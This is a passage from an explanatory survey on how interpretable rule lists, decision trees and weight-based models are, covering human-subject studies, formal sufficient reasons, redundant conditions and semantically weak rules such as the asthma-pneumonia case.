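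The researchers did not test rule lists, but the result probably applies to them too, since a rule list is a kind of decision tree. A list that handles common cases early takes less work to use than its length suggests. In Wang and Rudin's breast tumour list, for example, the average patient has to be checked against only about four of the six rules.

An explanation can also make people perform worse than they would without one. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) studied people learning simple two-player games, some of whom received rules that a machine had learned. The researchers proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. An explanation must not be too complex for a person to absorb, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem by simpler means. People who received an explanation within the window did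 significantly better than those who learned alone, while those who received one outside it did significantly worse.

This is stronger evidence against complex rules than the alien experiments provide, because it compares having an explanation with having none. It also suggests that the harm occurs because beginners may replace a rough method that works reasonably well with rules they cannot apply correctly. But the beginners in the study were trying to learn a skill, so the result does not show that a long rule list would harm someone who only needs to look up one prediction.

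### Tables, trees and layout

The same rules can take more or less effort to understand depending on their layout. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several formats using questions about credit scoring. People answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables, which arrange conditions and their outcomes in a grid, than with trees or written rules. Most also found tables the easiest to use.

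Other studies have found different formats to be best. Yuan and colleagues mention an experiment on investment strategies in which trees supported decisions better than tables. In another experiment, structured if-then-else text worked better than either trees or tables when people had to find the conditions for a particular action. These differences fit the match-mismatch hypothesis that the best notation depends on the task.

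Yuan and colleagues tested a simpler change, the layout of the rules. They used an unordered set of 18 rules with eight attributes and at most three conditions per rule. One group saw the rules as lines of text, in which the same attribute could appear anywhere. Another group saw them in a grid with a column for each attribute. The rules predicted the risk of an invented disease from levels of minerals such as calcium and zinc. The researchers chose this task because people in a pilot study had guessed answers from what they knew about diabetes.

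In the forward task, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person, for example someone with high calcium. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text, and the columns saved about 18 seconds. In the backward task, participants started from a prediction and looked for the most common value of an attribute among the rules that led to it. The columns saved about 7 seconds on this task, or 11 seconds when small graphics also replaced the words. Accuracy was high in every group and hardly changed.

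These savings are larger than the increases that several extra lines caused in the alien experiments, and they require no change to the model. Part of the difficulty of a long rule set is therefore searching through the text. Columns might help with a rule list too, but they would not show the conditions that "else" leaves out.

### Rules against weights

An alternative to rules is to give each attribute a weight, as a logistic regression does. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw a decision tree with two or three levels of forks, some saw weights, and others saw a mixture of the two. The researchers replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". They excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so these results also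 describe the more capable readers.

Participants correctly predicted the network's output 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine with the rules in view, but only 63.9% for both from memory. Guessing would give 50%, and the explanations matched the network's output in only 90% of cases, so even applying the rules perfectly would not have given a perfect score. Participants who saw weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

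Neither rules nor weights were better overall. With the explanations in view, people predicted the mushroom labels better from rules than from weights (78.7% against 65.6%). The mushroom data had more relationships that a simple sum cannot capture, and the tree for that data was slightly smaller. For wine, people who worked from memory did better with weights (72.3% against 63.9%). They also succeeded more often with weights when they had to change one attribute of a wine to alter the network's prediction (43.6% against 26.8%).

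Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a model of human memory that may explain why rules are harder to recall than weights. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to remember which attribute to check at each fork, its threshold and which branch to take. A path with three forks therefore requires ten memories, including one for the final label. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, a person would recall the whole path about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Forgetting one weight is less serious because the other weights may still lead to the right answer.

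Giving the trees three levels instead of two had no significant effect, so the experiment does not show that deeper trees are harder to remember. The exact numbers may have been a bigger problem. In an earlier round of interviews, one student compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

### The case for very short lists

Rules can be easy to remember if they are few and have no numerical thresholds. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, tested a "fast-and-frugal tree", which has only a few forks and at least one exit at each of them. This makes it a short rule list in the form of a diagram. Theirs tells soldiers at a checkpoint how to classify an approaching vehicle:

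- If it has more than one occupant, treat it as civilian.
- Else if it does not slow down or stop, treat it as hostile.
- Else if there are other signs of a threat, treat it as hostile.
- Else treat it as civilian.

The three conditions allow eight combinations of answers. The researchers compared the short tree with a complete tree and a table, which both spelled out all eight. All three formats gave the same answer for every vehicle. The 186 participants, nearly all civilians, watched videos of approaching vehicles and had to classify each combination correctly five times in a row. They then took a surprise memory test.

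| | Short tree | Complete tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of videos before passing | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The short tree did best on every measure. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their summary, but in their own tests, the effects on learning speed and errors were only small to medium-large. The difference in recall is the most impressive. People with weaker numerical skills also remembered the short tree well, but not the other two formats.

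This supports the defence of short lists, since people could apply and remember the tree despite its "else". It is less clear that the list form itself explains the tree's advantage over the table. The table used four rows for vehicles with several occupants where one would have been enough, so merging rows might have removed much of its disadvantage. Its readers also had to work with risk percentages, whereas the trees gave a simple classification.

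Short lists like this can also come from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) present an algorithm called CORELS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

λ is the penalty each rule adds to a list's score. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. Many earlier methods build a list step by step and don't establish whether a better one exists. When CORELS completes its search, it proves that no list made from the same candidate rules has a lower score.

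CORELS produced the three-rule list for re-arrest that Rudin cites. The list predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. It uses only five conditions and three attributes, and it predicts about as well as the proprietary tool. All three rules make the same prediction, so their order doesn't matter and a reader can treat them as alternatives.

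CORELS offers the best answer to concerns about size because it can often prove whether a list of three rules works as well as one of 50. If it does, nobody needs to study the longer list. However, the proof covers only the training data and the candidate rules that the algorithm received, and someone still has to choose λ. The number of possible lists also grows quickly with length. With 100 candidates, there are 970,200 ordered lists of three rules, but about 6 × 10¹⁹ lists of ten. CORELS can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but larger problems may still require too much computation.

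### When a short list is not enough

A short list works well when a few meaningful attributes carry most of the information. It is much less suitable for images, where a single attribute may be the brightness of one pixel. It may also fail when it is meant to describe an existing model, because a short description has to leave something out. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that completeness was important for helping people form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked.

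Rules can describe a neural network completely. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to rewrite any network as a tree that makes exactly the same predictions. In the tomato network from Lal and Mithal, each of the two internal numbers is either zero or positive, so there are at most four patterns, which reduce to a list with two rules and a default. Each additional internal number can double the number of patterns, so ten allow up to 1,024 and 100 allow more than 10³⁰.

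Many of these patterns cannot occur in practice, and each case follows only one path through the tree, but for a 100-unit network that path could still contain 100 tests. Each test would usually compare a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold, which is much harder to read than "age over 60". A person could not use such a tree, even though it reproduces the network exactly. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, some people needed more than 30 minutes to work through even a small network.

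In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also tried to describe small parts of a language model by rules. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Its attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a feature is a recurring pattern in their output. A typical rule is that if the text mentions a Canadian city and later contains "speaks", the word "English" becomes more likely. Each rule is easy to read, but it took around 100 of them to describe a majority of the features well.

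More than a quarter of the features in the first layer involved absence rules, in which a particular word prevents the usual effect. For instance, "Montreal" can stop "speaks" from making "English" more likely. A reader therefore has to look for exceptions as well as matches. Yuan and colleagues consider a list of more than about ten rules daunting, and these 100 rules describe only one of the model's many features.

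## Why the rule that applies may not be the reason for the prediction

Readers who find the right rule in a list will usually take its conditions as the reason for the prediction, which can be a mistake even when the list is short. In the disease list that Lakkaraju and colleagues printed, the third rule predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. Suppose it applies to a 65-year-old man with a BMI of 0.3 who does not smoke and has no risk of depression, no headaches and no tired disposition. The list would predict diabetes for him even if he were 25 and had a BMI of 0.1, because he would match none of the rules that predict anything else.

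### What a sufficient reason is

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction whatever the other facts are, and that would lose this guarantee if any one of them were left out. Many papers call it an abductive explanation. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, apply the idea to rule lists. Let v be the case, f(v) its prediction and S a set of attributes. S guarantees the prediction if

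for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every attribute i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

S is a sufficient reason if it passes this test but would fail it after losing any one attribute.

One sufficient reason for the 65-year-old man's prediction consists of four facts: he does not smoke, and he has no risk of depression, no headaches and no tired disposition. Another includes his age and BMI, along with the facts that he does not smoke and has no risk of depression. A case can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes, because the definition requires only that no fact in a reason can be left out. Sufficient reasons are a separate matter from what the man could change to get another prediction.

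### Two mistakes with a three-line list

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a small rule list for data with five attributes, x₁ to x₅, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The list never uses x₄ or x₅.

| Order | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | minus |
| Else if | x₃ is not 1 | plus |
| Else | (default rule) | minus |

When all five attributes are 1, the top rule applies and the list predicts minus. The rule's two conditions are a sufficient reason for that prediction. But x₃ = 1 is also a sufficient reason, since it prevents the only rule that predicts plus from applying. If x₁ and x₂ changed, the default rule would apply and still predict minus. A reader who looks only at the rule that applied would miss the role of x₃.

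The opposite mistake is to treat a rule's conditions as sufficient when they are not. In a case with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the middle rule applies and the list predicts plus. But x₃ = 0 does not guarantee that prediction, because a case with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 gets minus. The sufficient reason is x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, and the x₁ part comes from a rule that did not apply. The printed condition is nearly sufficient here, since x₃ = 0 leads to plus in eight of the nine combinations of x₁ and x₂, but a reader could not tell that from the rule alone.

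*No silver bullet* describes a method people could use by hand. The reader lists the attributes in the rule that applied. Then, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, she adds the attribute in the first condition that the case fails. The resulting facts always guarantee the prediction, and the method gives the right answer for the case with x₁ = 0. For the all-ones case, it finds x₁ and x₂ but misses x₃.

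The method can also produce more facts than necessary, because rules further down the list can make some of them redundant. In a longer example from the same paper, the top rule predicts 1 if x₁ and x₃ are both 1. The next rule predicts 0 if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are all 1, and it applies to a case in which x₁, x₃ and x₅ are 0. A reader might add x₃ = 0 to rule out the top rule, for four facts in total. She could then drop x₂ = 1, because a later rule predicts 0 whenever x₄ and x₆ are 1, and x₃ = 0 rules out the only rule in between. If she had used x₁ = 0 to rule out the top rule, she would have needed all four facts.

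### Four conditions where two are enough

Redundancy is easier to see in an eight-line list that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva made by copying out the paths of a decision tree and adding a default rule. Each attribute in this list is 0 or 1.

| Order | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| Else if | x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| Else if | x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 | 1 |
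| Else if | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| Else if | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| Else if | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| Else if | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| Else | (default rule) | 1 |

If x₂ is 0 and the other attributes are 1, the sixth rule, which has four conditions, applies and predicts 1. But x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to guarantee that prediction. With those two values unchanged, the third rule would predict 1 if x₁ were 0, and the seventh rule would predict 1 if x₁ and x₂ were both 1.

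This list is longer than it needs to be, because it makes the same predictions as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, predict 1; else if x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, predict 1; else predict 0". In the shorter version, the conditions of the rule that applies are exactly the sufficient reason. Both versions have the same sufficient reasons, since these depend only on a model's predictions, but a good list makes them easier to find.

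Rewriting a list doesn't always solve the problem. The three-line list could begin with "if x₃ = 1, minus; else if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, minus", and a reader could then trust both rules as printed. But plus would become the default prediction, which has no printed conditions.

### Why lists are hard and trees are easier

A simple procedure for finding a sufficient reason starts with everything known about the case, leaves out each fact in turn, and puts it back only if the prediction could then change. This takes one round per attribute. Checking whether the prediction could change is the difficult part, since 20 unknown yes-or-no attributes allow 1,048,576 combinations.

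Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding a sufficient reason in a rule list is NP-hard. In other words, a method that was quick for every list would also provide quick methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle into a rule list:

1. Take a puzzle with yes-or-no attributes and a set of constraints, such as "A or B or not C". Nobody knows a quick method that can always tell whether some combination of answers satisfies every constraint.
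2. For each constraint, write a rule that catches the cases that break it. Here the rule is "if not A and not B and C, predict minus".
3. End the list with "else predict plus". A case reaches this line only if it breaks no constraint, so the list can predict plus only if the puzzle has a solution.
4. Take any case that gets minus and ask for a sufficient reason. If the puzzle has no solution, the list always predicts minus, so no facts are needed and the sufficient reason is empty. If there is a solution, the reason must contain at least one fact.

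A quick way to find sufficient reasons would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva argue slightly less directly, using the problem of checking whether given conditions guarantee a prediction. They also show that sufficient reasons are hard to find in decision sets, so removing the order of the rules does not make the task easy.

Decision trees are easier because each path includes all the conditions for reaching its end. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a method that compares a case with every path to a different prediction. The eight-line list came from a tree, so it can serve as an example, again with the case in which x₂ is 0 and the other attributes are 1.

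| Path to prediction 0 | Attributes on which the case differs |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₄ |

A reason must include at least one attribute from every row to block all four paths. The last two rows require x₃ and x₄, which also block the other two paths, so these two attributes are enough. The computation needed grows only modestly with the size of the tree. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest attributes is NP-hard even for trees, but a reader rarely needs the smallest one.

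The shortcut does not work for rule lists in general. Each fork in a rule list tests a whole rule instead of a single attribute, so the number of separate paths can grow as fast as the number of combinations behind an effective condition.

### Redundant conditions in tree paths

A tree's path can still be a poor explanation. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, every accurate tree has a path with many unnecessary conditions. For example, suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of ten sensors detects smoke. A tree has to check the sensors one after another. If only the last one detects smoke, the path contains ten conditions, although smoke at that sensor is enough to sound the alarm.

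A rule list does better on this example. It can have ten rules of the form "if this sensor detects smoke, sound the alarm", and each rule states a sufficient reason.

Redundant paths are also common in trees learned from data. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from algorithms that aim for the best balance of accuracy and small size, and found redundancy in 55% to 75% of the paths. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, one path tested five attributes when two were enough. *No silver bullet* mentions a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary.

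The same paper measured redundancy in rule lists from CN2, a well-known learning algorithm. It used the hand method described above to explain each prediction, then checked how many attributes a solver could remove from each explanation. On the worst dataset, the solver removed about half on average. In many datasets, some explanations had no redundant attributes, while in others 80% or more were redundant.

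### When a reader can take a rule at face value

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows when the conditions of a rule in a decision set can serve as its explanation. A rule's conditions guarantee its prediction if no rule with a different prediction overlaps with it. The conditions are a sufficient reason for the prediction if the decision set contains no harmful overlap and the rule has no redundant conditions. Both results require each condition to name a specific value, such as "colour is blue".

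A condition can be redundant for two reasons. It may follow from other conditions in the same rule, as "age over 10" does in a rule about people with a salary if only adults have salaries. Or another rule may make the same prediction for the cases that the condition excludes. For example, if one rule requires a salary and a size other than 140, and another makes the same prediction for everyone with a salary and a size of 140, the size requirement makes no difference to the prediction.

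Siala and colleagues leave rule lists out of their study because they are difficult to explain, but part of their result also applies to rule lists. A rule in a list guarantees its prediction if no case can match both that rule and an earlier one with a different prediction. The top rule of the three-line list meets this condition, but "x₃ is not 1" does not. Every rule in the CORELS re-arrest list meets it, because all three predict re-arrest. A reader of that list can therefore correctly conclude that "more than three prior offences" is enough for it to predict re-arrest.

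In learned decision sets, rules with different predictions can often apply to the same case. Siala and colleagues tested this with two rule-learning tools, Orange and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% could apply to the same case for Orange, whose sets had 175 rules on average, and 99% could for Boomer. Boomer's result is weak evidence about ordinary decision sets, because Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. Both tools produced very few redundant conditions.

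Decision trees had the reverse problem. Their paths cannot overlap, but 175 of the 196 classification trees from the popular library scikit-learn had conditions that other paths made unnecessary. About a third of the conditions in those trees were unnecessary.

The overlap figures count logically possible cases, however rare. Two rules about different attributes overlap unless something rules out the combination. The researchers automatically supplied facts about single attributes, for example that a length of 17 cannot also be above 30, but not facts that connect different attributes. A rule for men and a rule for pregnant patients would count as overlapping if sex and pregnancy were separate attributes. The figures therefore probably overstate the problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted only overlaps among patients in their data. This may understate the problem, since a new patient can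 still satisfy two conflicting rules, as *No silver bullet* points out.

### Testing rules that are meant to be sufficient

Some methods try to find sufficient conditions directly. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a black-box model's predictions one at a time. It looks for a rule that "anchors" the prediction, so that changing the other attributes does not affect it. A solver can test such a rule by searching for a case that satisfies it but gets a different prediction.

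*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports the results of this test for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The share of anchors that failed was 3.0% on a dataset of loans, but between 80.5% and 99.7% on four other datasets about income, re-arrest and credit.

Siala and colleagues generated anchors for three datasets and four types of model, then looked for pairs that had different predictions but could apply to the same case. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs with different predictions conflicted in this way. At least one anchor in each conflicting pair must be insufficient to guarantee its prediction, because the model can give a case only one prediction. More accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts.

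Anchors can be unreliable even when the conflict rate is low, because an anchor can be wrong without contradicting any other anchor. For boosted trees on the re-arrest data, only 0.31% of pairs conflicted, but Marques-Silva reports that over 99% of the anchors failed individually on that dataset.

Marques-Silva acknowledges that his figures treat every combination of attributes as possible. Later tests that accounted for patterns in the data gave better results on average. An anchor that fails only for a bizarre combination may still work well in ordinary cases, but it does not show that the other attributes are irrelevant.

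### How much this matters for ordinary lists

All five of these papers have Marques-Silva as an author. Anyone can check the proofs, but how much they matter depends on whether a reader needs a guaranteed reason and has to find it without help.

Software can find the reason for a prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 rule lists on 72 datasets, each with 6 to 2,055 rules. A laptop found every sufficient reason for every case within the 30-minute limit per list. *No silver bullet* reports that checking one explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second. A bank or hospital could therefore print a sufficient reason beside each prediction. This is a good practical solution, but anyone who uses it can no longer claim that the list explains itself. The reasons can also be long, averaging almost 16 attributes on one dataset. Most cases had only one sufficient reason, but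 when there are several, someone has to choose which to show.

Another reply is that NP-hardness describes how the work can grow as lists get longer, which implies little about a list of five rules. A patient reader can check such a list by looking for a way to reach each rule that has a different prediction. Lists with one condition per rule are manageable at any length. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out algorithms that produce very short lists, partly because they considered those lists too small to be of interest. Their measurements therefore don't cover the lists that defenders of the format recommend most.

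Even short lists can mislead, as the three-line example shows. The best evidence from human readers is the true-or-false test that Lakkaraju and colleagues gave their students, because its questions were about sufficiency. The results suggest that people can often judge sufficiency in a list of 11 rules, though they make more mistakes than with a rule set. *No silver bullet*, which includes no tests with people, is more pessimistic about the average decision-maker.

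Redundancy may do harm even in a small model. Izza and colleagues argue that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. This is a better argument than Marques-Silva's, which is that if redundancy were acceptable, one could simply list every attribute as the explanation. His argument isn't convincing, because a reader can tolerate one unnecessary condition out of three without tolerating 50. Izza and colleagues also don't treat all sufficient reasons as equally informative. For trees, they prefer reasons that use only attributes on the path the case followed. A similar preference in the all-ones example would favour x₁ and x₂ over x₃, even though x₃ alone is a shorter reason.

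Requiring a guarantee can be too strict if the guarantee must cover impossible cases. If x₁ and x₂ can never both be 1 unless x₃ is also 1, the exception to the middle rule of the three-line list cannot occur, and a reader can rely on "x₃ is not 1, so plus". Izza and colleagues show how to add such constraints for decision trees, and the calculation remains quick if the constraints have a simple if-then form. However, a solver can use only the constraints it is given, and Siala and colleagues note that a user may not know all of them. Constraints inferred from data may rule out a combination only because no past patient had it. If the next patient does, an explanation that treats the combination as impossible would be wrong.

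## Rules that fit the data but carry little meaning

A rule is semantically weak if it fits the data but doesn't help the reader understand why its conditions should lead to its prediction. Suppose a list predicts a low risk of dying from pneumonia for everyone with asthma. "The patient has asthma" is then a sufficient reason, because it guarantees the prediction, but most people would still want to know how asthma could lower that risk. Whether a rule is semantically weak depends on the reader, since a doctor may easily understand a rule that puzzles a patient.

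### Where the meaning goes missing

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) includes a rule list with several faults. An algorithm called FOCL learned the list from 300 patients' records to help doctors detect early dementia. The attributes are age, sex, years of education and the answers to two standard memory tests. In one task, patients repeat a name and address until they get them right, then try to recall them a few minutes later.

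| Order | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | more than 5 years of education and does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street | normal |
| Else if | more than 2 repetitions before reciting the address correctly and age over 86 | normal |
| Else if | more than 9 years of education and fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | normal |
| Else | (default rule) | impaired |

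Four of the seven conditions contradict medical knowledge. Wrong answers, slow learning and old age should all make dementia more likely, but here they lead to "normal". Suppose a 60-year-old woman with 12 years of education knows neither the date nor the street and makes three mistakes recalling the address. The list classifies her as normal. If she knew the date, she would match none of the three rules, and the list would classify her as impaired.

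The cut-offs are arbitrary too. The list requires more than 5 years of education in one rule and more than 9 in another, and a reader cannot find out why. Those values happened to separate the patients in the training data well. Other cut-offs are meaningful. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that a blood urea nitrogen level above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding, so a doctor would understand a rule that used this threshold.

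An attribute may also mean something other than its name suggests. In Caruana and colleagues' data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% are listed with a heart rate of 0. A 0 means that nobody measured the rate or that it was assumed to be normal, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A rule such as "heart rate below 10, lower risk" might fit these data well, but anyone who took it literally would think it described dying patients.

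Conditions that make sense separately can be puzzling together. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has been a European Capital of Culture and is home to many book publishers. Both conditions concern culture, so people tend to accept the rule. They find it less plausible if the second condition is instead that many airlines were founded there.

A condition can also stand in for a cause that the rule does not mention. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea measurement had a lower risk of death, although skipping the test does not protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so the missing measurement reflects a doctor's impression of the patient.

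### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example, which comes from a mid-1990s project. Researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

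In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner.

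These invented figures show how the pattern can arise:

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| No asthma | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,130 of 10,000 (11.3%) |

Patients with asthma do worse than other patients under either kind of care, but they do better overall because nine in ten of them receive intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others. An algorithm without treatment data can learn only from the overall results in the last column.

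A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that had made the rule true. If all 1,000 patients with asthma in the table received ordinary care, about 300 would die instead of 84. The number may be even higher, since doctors probably reserved ordinary care for the mildest cases. Measuring the rule's accuracy on new patients would not reveal the danger if those patients came from hospitals that treated asthma the same way.

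The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on the measure that Letham and colleagues used for their stroke lists, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have too. They knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma attribute, but they worried that they had no way to find other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that anyone could correct by changing one weight.

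This is a strong argument for readable models, though not for rule lists in particular, since the project ended up using weights rather than rules. The rule was also easy to question because it had a single condition and contradicted a common belief. Caruana's remark that questioning it takes no medical background is fair, but the researchers still needed doctors to explain it. A lay reader without a doctor to ask might think of her own explanation and accept the rule.

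Other rules from the same data would be harder for a lay reader to question. About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model that lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care, but present this as something to investigate. Their model adds separate contributions from each attribute and some pairs of attributes, so they could remove the asthma contribution without changing the rest.

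Correcting a rule list takes more work. If an editor deletes the asthma rule, later rules apply to the patients it covered, but the percentages in those rules were calculated from other patients. Relearning the list without the asthma attribute might not help either, because the data also record wheezing, which the new list could use instead.

### A correct rule without its reason

Rules that people write by hand can also carry little meaning. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, used several hundred rules from medical experts to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. Because it performed well, its developers expected the rules to be good teaching material and built a program called GUIDON to teach them to medical students. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* why this was harder than they expected. His main example is the rule "If the patient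 is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

The rule is correct and almost impossible to misapply, but it leaves out the reasoning behind it. Clancey reconstructs the missing steps like this:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change → do not give tetracycline

Someone who knows only the rule against giving tetracycline to children under 8 cannot tell whether the drug would poison a young child, fail to work or stain the teeth. If no other drug would work against a life-threatening infection, a doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth might decide that staining is the lesser harm. Knowing the reason would also help a reader understand the age limit. In his notes on the original article, Clancey (1993) gave the age as 7 instead of 8, and a reader could not detect the change from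 the rule alone.

MYCIN could answer "why?" only by displaying the rule it was trying to apply and the goal the rule served. Nobody had recorded why the rules were true, so it could not provide the reasons. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, many had no explanation or came up with one slowly and tentatively. Clancey concludes that doctors don't consciously go through the intermediate steps, which are the same from one patient to the next.

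How much explanation is missing depends on the kind of rule. Clancey finds that some of MYCIN's rules rest on a definition, an identifying property or a fact about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. Saying so is enough to explain these rules. Rules that rest on a cause need much more. In his example, a rule about white blood cells goes directly from a count below 2.5 to three kinds of bacteria. It leaves out the argument that a low count means a weakened immune system, which makes the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body without causing harm.

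Some conditions in MYCIN's rules are not medical reasons. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition only reflects the assumption that younger patients are not alcoholics, but a reader might think it means that alcohol becomes dangerous at that age. The numbers in the rules can also mislead, because they look like probabilities. Clancey says that a figure such as the 0.4 beside *E. coli* generally also reflects how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

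Adding the missing steps to a rule's explanation requires deciding where to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds, while most people are satisfied once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know. He tested this idea with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each one to a stage of infection, such as how the organism enters the body.

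He did not want to build all these steps into the rules, because many of them cannot be observed in a patient and an experienced doctor works faster without them. Wallis and Shortliffe likewise say that MYCIN's rules were largely designed for efficiency and often omit mechanisms that experts know but novices may need. The rules that suit experts best may therefore be the least informative for everyone else. For example, Wallis and Shortliffe mention a rule that recommends carbenicillin together with another type of antibiotic without explaining that the two drugs reinforce each other.

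A satisfying explanation of a rule can be false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. In the abstract of his 1993 notes, he calls such justifications after-the-fact rationales that help people interpret a rule and improve it later. He no longer regards them as showing that the rule is correct.

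### Why algorithms learn such rules

A reader who doesn't understand the tetracycline rule can ask an expert for the reason behind it, but a learned rule may not have one. According to Fürnkranz (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, a common assumption in data mining is that a good explanation is one that fits the data well. The score that CORELS minimizes, for example, doesn't measure meaning. Gabriel, in *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, points out that the measures that guide rule learning don't use the names of the attributes, so an algorithm of this kind would learn the same list if someone replaced "age" with "column 17".

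This matters most when attributes are correlated, because a meaningless attribute can then do the work of a meaningful one. Suppose a bank has data on 1,000 past borrowers, including whether each had missed a payment before and whether each used a prepaid phone:

| Missed a payment | Prepaid phone | Borrowers | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 180 | 144 |
| yes | no | 20 | 10 |
| no | yes | 20 | 11 |
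| no | no | 780 | 39 |

The list "if missed a payment, default; else repay" makes 96 mistakes, while "if prepaid phone, default; else repay" makes 94, so an algorithm that counts mistakes will choose the phone list. The two lists disagree on only 40 borrowers. The phone list classifies 21 of them correctly and the missed-payment list 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding "else if missed a payment, default" to the phone list leaves the number of mistakes at 94, so any penalty for extra rules will remove the condition that a loan officer would understand.

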